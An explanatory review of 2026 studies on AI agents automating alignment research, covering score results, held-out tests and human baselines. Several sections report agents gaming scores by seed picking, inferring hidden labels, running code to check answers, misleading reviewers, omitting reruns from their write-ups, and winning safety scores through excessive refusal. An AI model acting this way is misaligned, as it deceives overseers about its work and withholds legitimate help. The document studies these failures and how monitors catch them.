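*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) used a teacher model with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23.

They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same task. Each agent had its own workspace, the code for the known methods, and a forum for sharing results with the others. Each started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. The workspaces contained no correct labels. An agent sent its predictions to a server, which returned the PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had reached 0.97. The search cost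 about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 is large, but the people and the agents did different work. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in about 112 hours tuning existing methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. Wen and colleagues do not report how many submissions the agents made or how many training runs the human tuning used.

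One of the simpler discoveries suggests that the human baseline could have been stronger. It trains the student for two passes on the half of the data where the teacher was most confident, then for three passes on all of it at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68. Training on the teacher's confident labels was already one of the four known methods, so a small change to a known method apparently tripled the best human result. Some of the 0.68 may also come from selection bias, and no published experiment separates that bias from the effect of the change.

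The study provides some evidence about how to run such a search. A second team of nine agents, which had no separate starting suggestions, soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though the study compared only one team of each kind. During development, Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before seeing any results, which worked much worse. This was the closest they came to plain sampling, which Gideoni and colleagues had found competitive with code evolution. But they give no figures for this result and say they did not confirm their development findings at full scale.

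### How one of the methods works

An agent's method called EM Posterior reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats the teacher's label as evidence about the right answer, which may turn out to be wrong:

1. The untrained student compares each pair of answers several times, with different prompt wordings and with the answers in both orders. Each comparison gives a margin, log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive when the student favours answer A.
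2. For each pair, the program records the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the student and the teacher agree.
3. From these four features, it estimates how often the teacher is right on pairs of that kind. There are no correct labels to check against, so it chooses the error rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Bayes' rule combines the student's opinion with the teacher's label to give a probability that A is the better answer.
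5. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
6. The trained student's predictions go into a new estimate of the teacher's errors, which gives new probabilities. The method does two rounds of this.

Suppose the student's margins give A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chose B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such pairs, the probability of A is

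(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.21, and the teacher's choice stands. All of this depends on the untrained student having opinions worth listening to.

### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

Wen and colleagues tested two methods that the agents had found on the chat task on two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions were correct and judging whether programs were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned result on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions,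 which were much weaker on code.

These results are better evidence than the 0.97 because the new tasks were not used to find the methods. But the tests used the same two models, and retuning on each task made some selection possible.

The team also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the model's opinions well enough, since they asked only for a one-letter choice and the margins were too weak to correct many labels. Anthropic describes EM Posterior as the agents' most effective method, but its PGR of 0.78 was well below the best method's 0.97. Nobody has reported a production test of that higher-scoring method.

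The April study therefore supports the claim that, on these two small models, the best method found beats four tuned alternatives on three tasks. It does not establish that the search itself works better than a simpler procedure, because no simpler procedure had the same 800 hours.

### Lucky seeds and unlimited submissions

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some inferred hidden labels from small changes in the score. In the most extreme case of seed picking, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the version with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. According to Anthropic, the team detected and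 disqualified the entries that used these tricks.

Picking seeds is the simplest form of selection bias, and the agents could do it as often as they liked because the server accepted unlimited submissions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. New seeds alone would not fix this, because the methods may also have adapted to the test questions. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

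An ordinary held-out test did not catch the shortcuts either. Each task had a second set of test questions from a different source or level of difficulty, and the shortcuts also worked on the second sets for mathematics and code. The most common answer to a mathematics problem, for example, tends to be right wherever the problem comes from. Wen and colleagues recommend testing discovered methods on entirely new datasets.

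### Ten alignment failures

The second study, from August 2026, had much stronger controls. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each one until they stopped making progress or reached 48 hours. Every method they proposed trained a small open model (2 to 7 billion weights) for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

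The agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, much like PGR. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not get a high score by improving on only one benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 55% but the geometric mean is only 32%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the geometric mean is zero.

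| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 152 | 67% |
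| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 188 | 39% |
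| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

The last column shows the best of many noisy scores on benchmarks the agents were optimising for, so it would be weak evidence on its own.

### Hidden benchmarks, an audit and frozen descriptions

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark in files that the agents had no permission to read. It tested the same failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, for example, only the hidden benchmark had the model use software tools. For all ten failures, the method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden one. This was a proper held-out test because nobody had used the hidden benchmark to choose the method.

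The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to pick one of the leading methods for further study, so they needed another independent test. They used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test, and rates its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. They had not used these ratings to select anything. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods made the models safer on almost every failure. The methods also helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

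As another control, an agent had to write a short paper before training, giving its reasons, data and settings but no results. The system froze this text, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something different. The agent therefore could not invent a new rationale after seeing its score. Freezing does not reduce selection bias, since an agent with 200 frozen descriptions has still had 200 chances, but it does record how many chances the agent had.

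After the runs, a monitor searched 1,601 agent trajectories, the records of what the agents did and thought, for cheating. It confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%, which the researchers excluded. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor was itself a Claude model, and the true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%.

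The check on general ability was weaker. It rejected a method only if the model had clearly become worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and with these sample sizes a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its own margin of error, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance, so the safety gains probably came with some loss of instruction-following ability.

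Even so, the August study gives good evidence that the methods found reduce the failures they target. It also gives some evidence about intent, because the audit looked for the bad behaviour in situations unlike those in the benchmarks.

### What a single benchmark can miss

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise only one benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two held-out benchmarks. They conclude that the method had learned only the surface features of one benchmark.

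The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the main study's hidden benchmark, so someone who had relied on that benchmark alone would have concluded that the method worked in general. A single held-out test can share whatever feature a method exploits, so using several different tests is safer.

The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams made progress on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was within 0.03 of zero. On two of the benchmarks, methods that made the model refuse harmless requests scored far higher than other methods, and the researchers had to reject them.

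Refusals caused the same problem in a larger experiment. Twelve agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion weights to avoid ten kinds of harm at once, using Petri ratings as the score. The best accepted method scored 21.6 and was right at the limit on refusals that the researchers had set in advance. A rejected method reached 48.0 by refusing more. Of the 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal. Without that limit, the search would have returned a model that looked much safer mainly because it was less helpful.

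A model with a higher search score could also behave worse in the audit. In one variation, agents could train models only with methods that a judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, this raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the resulting model did worse in the audit than the one from the ordinary search, and barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the surprising method matched the ordinary search's score and did much better in the audit.

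### Thirty human ideas without a second attempt

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers as a human baseline. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented every idea and trained it with three seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which their search overtook after 6.4 hours on average.

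The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. Each failure had one to seven human ideas, against roughly 150 methods from the agents. For power seeking, there were 162 methods and one human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' figure is too high because it is a maximum, and that this is not a direct comparison.

The 6.4 hours the agents took to beat the best human idea are more informative than their final scores. At the pace of these runs, five agents would have tested perhaps 20 or 30 methods by then, with feedback along the way, while the human researchers had only a handful of ideas and no feedback. A fairer test would compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, or give the human researchers the same feedback and number of attempts.

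A better-replicated experiment tested whether human ideas help as starting points. Thirty runs each began from one human idea, and in another thirty the agents chose their own starting points. The two groups reached similar scores. The agents apparently did not need to be given a starting idea, although all of them had read a survey of methods that people had published.

### The missing baseline

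The August study also includes two sets of ablations on sycophancy. One set removed parts of the agents' working environment and compared the best score after 150 methods:

| Agents' environment | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 23.3% |
| No shared forum | 17.1% |
| No internet or literature survey | 20.7% |
| No internet, but a prepared survey | 29.4% |

Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed from each other by more than these figures do, so the order could easily change. The other set restricted the training methods. Agents limited to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Allowing one more technique, in which the model also learns from a frozen copy of itself, raised this to 18.7%, and agents without restrictions reached 26.4%. The choices available to the agents therefore seem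 to have mattered a great deal, as they did in NAS.

None of the ablations tests a simpler search with the same budget. One suitable baseline would have Claude write 150 methods without seeing any scores, then test them all and keep the best. Another would use 150 trials to tune the published methods in the agents' survey. The second is especially relevant because the agents stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. At about half an hour of training per method, either baseline would take about 75 GPU-hours for each failure.

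A separate experiment hints at what such a baseline might show. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions in the ranking, excluding any that failed the ability check or did not improve every benchmark. A lower audit rating means a safer result.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
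| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

A method from the middle of the ranking did about as well in the audit as the winner. On prompt injection, it produced a 6.2-point improvement, compared with the winner's 6.6. This resembles the narrow search spaces of NAS, where an average architecture was nearly as good as the best. The comparison isn't quite one with random sampling, because many of the methods built on earlier results. Chen and colleagues also caution that testing four methods for each of two failures cannot show whether the gains level off. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that the last hundred attempts made the models safer, and the study as a whole does not test the claim about the search.

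### An invention that the models had not seen

Two studies from October 2026 compared AI researchers with human ones in different ways. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one. Success was judged against SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for it to be in either model's training data.

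On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. With the same training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to benefit from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone who read only the write-ups would have wrongly believed that the models had made discoveries.

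Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, but neither matched the original result. Astra did best, using part of the method without naming it.

This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because SDPO is a published success. A failed human project could not have become the standard, while each model's one project counted whether or not it worked. The test therefore shows that these models did not reliably produce an invention of SDPO's quality with 3,000 GPU-hours, but it does not show how often human researchers would. The test also covers only one task. Its result counts against a claim about the search, at least for these models and for new methods.

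### The same score with less compute

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came closer to an equal-budget test. They measured how efficiently human and AI researchers use compute for experiments on eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The researchers designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor.

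Their main measure, the compute multiplier, is

compute the expert needed / compute the model needed,

for both to reach the same score. If the expert's final result took 40 hours and the model got there in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed so much between tasks. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, and an expert's cost $9,123.

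Several choices make this result more convincing than the other comparisons with humans. Experts and models had the same compute and feedback, and both could revise their ideas. Both saw only validation scores, and the final result came from separate test data. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the best expert attempt on each task with each model's average over six runs, so selection bias favoured the humans.

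TasteVal supports the claim that Opus 5.5 searches more efficiently than experts on these tasks, finding equally good solutions with less experimental compute. It has no random-search baseline. The closest comparison is o1, an older model that mostly tried different settings of its first working solution and had a multiplier of 0.07. This suggests that simple tuning would not do well on these tasks, though o1 was also weaker in other ways.

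The models were worse than the experts at handling noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical experiments, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

The October results are probably compatible, despite appearing contradictory, because they concern different skills as well as different models. TasteVal rewards steady improvement on a clear score, while Epoch AI asked for something new. The winning TasteVal solutions mostly combined known techniques. Every component of the 540 solutions that models submitted had a precedent in the literature, as did every component of the experts' solutions.

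The table sets out how many attempts each side had in the four studies.

| Study | AI attempts | Human attempts | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 800 hours, unlimited submissions | Seven days by two people, known methods only | AI |
| August | Best of 44 to 221 methods per failure | Best of one to seven ideas per failure, no revision | AI |
| Epoch AI | One project per model | One method, already known to work | Human |
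| TasteVal | Average of six runs per task | Best of two or more runs per task | Human, slightly |

### The case for automating gradable problems

Wen and colleagues argue that automated research is already practical for problems where a program can grade the result. Agents cost little and can work in parallel, so many attempts may make up for weaker judgement about which ideas are promising. Human researchers could then work on vaguer problems and on designing good tests. Chen and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. They estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

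Another trial used a model close to release, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve it. The agent's best solution used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had chosen that solution from more than 50 by its score on the same audit, so this trial lacked the independent test that made the main experiments convincing.

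The argument is persuasive if the goal is to find usable methods. An organisation that needs a less deceptive model may not care whether plain sampling would have found the same method. But the quoted costs leave out the work of making a problem gradable. In April, agents found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted, and in August the researchers needed hidden data, monitors, an audit and a limit on refusals.

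Wen and colleagues hope that agents will eventually help with problems that are hard to grade. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, people could use it to train other agents to judge research on those problems. The failures on code and in production suggest that the current methods are not general enough. Models also still lack this judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans.
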